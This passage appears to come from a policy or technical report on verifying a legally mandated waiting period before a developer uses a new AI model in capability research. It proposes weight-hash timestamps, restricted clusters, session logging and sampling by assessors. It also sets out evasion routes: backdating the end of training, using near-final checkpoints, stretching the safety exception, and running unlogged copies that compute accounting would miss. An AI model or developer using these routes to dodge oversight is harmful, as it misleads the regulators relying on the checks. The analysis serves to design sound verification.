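A proposal from November 2026 would make completeness a legal issue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to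 90 days, but that Anthropic is adopting only 14 for now and may lengthen the period. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) explains that the 14 days begin after training. During that time, Anthropic may use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research that aims to make future models more capable.

Write *a* for the end of training and *b* for the first use of the model in capability research. If *U* is a latest-date bound on *a* and *L* is an earliest-date bound on *b*, then

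*b* − *a* ≥ *L* − *U*

so the developer has to show that *L* is at least 14 days after *U*. It can easily obtain *U* by timestamping the hash of the final weights. But *L* has to apply to the first use of the model, and a use is the first only if there was no earlier one. A beacon value in the first recorded session dates that session and nothing else.

On the invented timeline, training ends on 20 May, so a 14-day wait would end on 3 June. A 60-day wait would end on 19 July and a 90-day wait on 18 August, both after the public release on 1 July. Once the model was released, the developer's researchers could reach it through ordinary customer accounts, and competitors could use it for their own research. Lawmakers who chose either of these longer waits would have to specify whether each kind of use is allowed.

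The rule must also define when the period starts. A checkpoint saved on 10 May could be almost as capable as the final one, and a rule that applies only after training would not clearly forbid researchers from using it. The developer could also declare training finished on 6 May, call the next two weeks of training "refinement", and end its wait on 20 May. Publishing a hash of the 6 May weights would expose this, because the released version would have a different hash and the developer would have to explain the change. Someone must also decide whether a model is significantly more capable. If the company decides, outsiders will have the same difficulty as with Anthropic's 30-day rule for risk discussions.

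The exception for safety work is harder to check. Suppose the new model writes a filter that removes dangerous text from the training data and also removes a lot of useless text. The filter makes the next model safer and probably more capable. A log can show that the model wrote the filter, but a person has to judge whether the exception allowed it.

To show that it had kept the wait, the developer would need several kinds of evidence:

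1. On 20 May, it registers the hash of the final weights in a public log, and it later accounts for any difference from the release version.
2. Until 3 June, it keeps the weights on a restricted cluster that only named safety and security teams can use, and logs every change to the permissions. Parekh reports that Anthropic already has restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.
3. It logs every session with the model's hash, the team and the project, and registers a hash of this log every hour.
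4. Embedded assessors read a random sample of sessions, look for the new model's work in the code and data for the next one, and interview the capability researchers.

As with replayed training segments, a random sample of 300 sessions would very probably expose the developer if 1% of the logged sessions broke the rule. Sampling logs would not catch an unlogged copy of the model, and compute accounting would probably miss one too, because running it on 16 chips for 14 days takes 5,376 chip-hours, or 0.08% of what the developer's 20,000 chips provide in that time. Interviews are more promising, because a company would probably need many researchers using the new model to speed up work on the next one noticeably, and any of them could tell an assessor.

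Charnock and colleagues say that embedded assessors could in future check whether developers keep such pacing commitments. For now, Anthropic's wait is voluntary, and according to Parekh, Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could make the wait legally enforceable in California by adding it to its published safety framework, because SB 53 penalizes large developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

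Anthropic's other delay is much easier to check. The company has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If the invented developer promised the same and secretly trained on 16,000 chips for those six weeks, it would use 16.1 million chip-hours, or 80% of its total capacity. An assessor with access to the cluster's records would be very unlikely to miss that. The developer could also show that the recorded run didn't start before January by using a beacon value published that month as the run's random seed.
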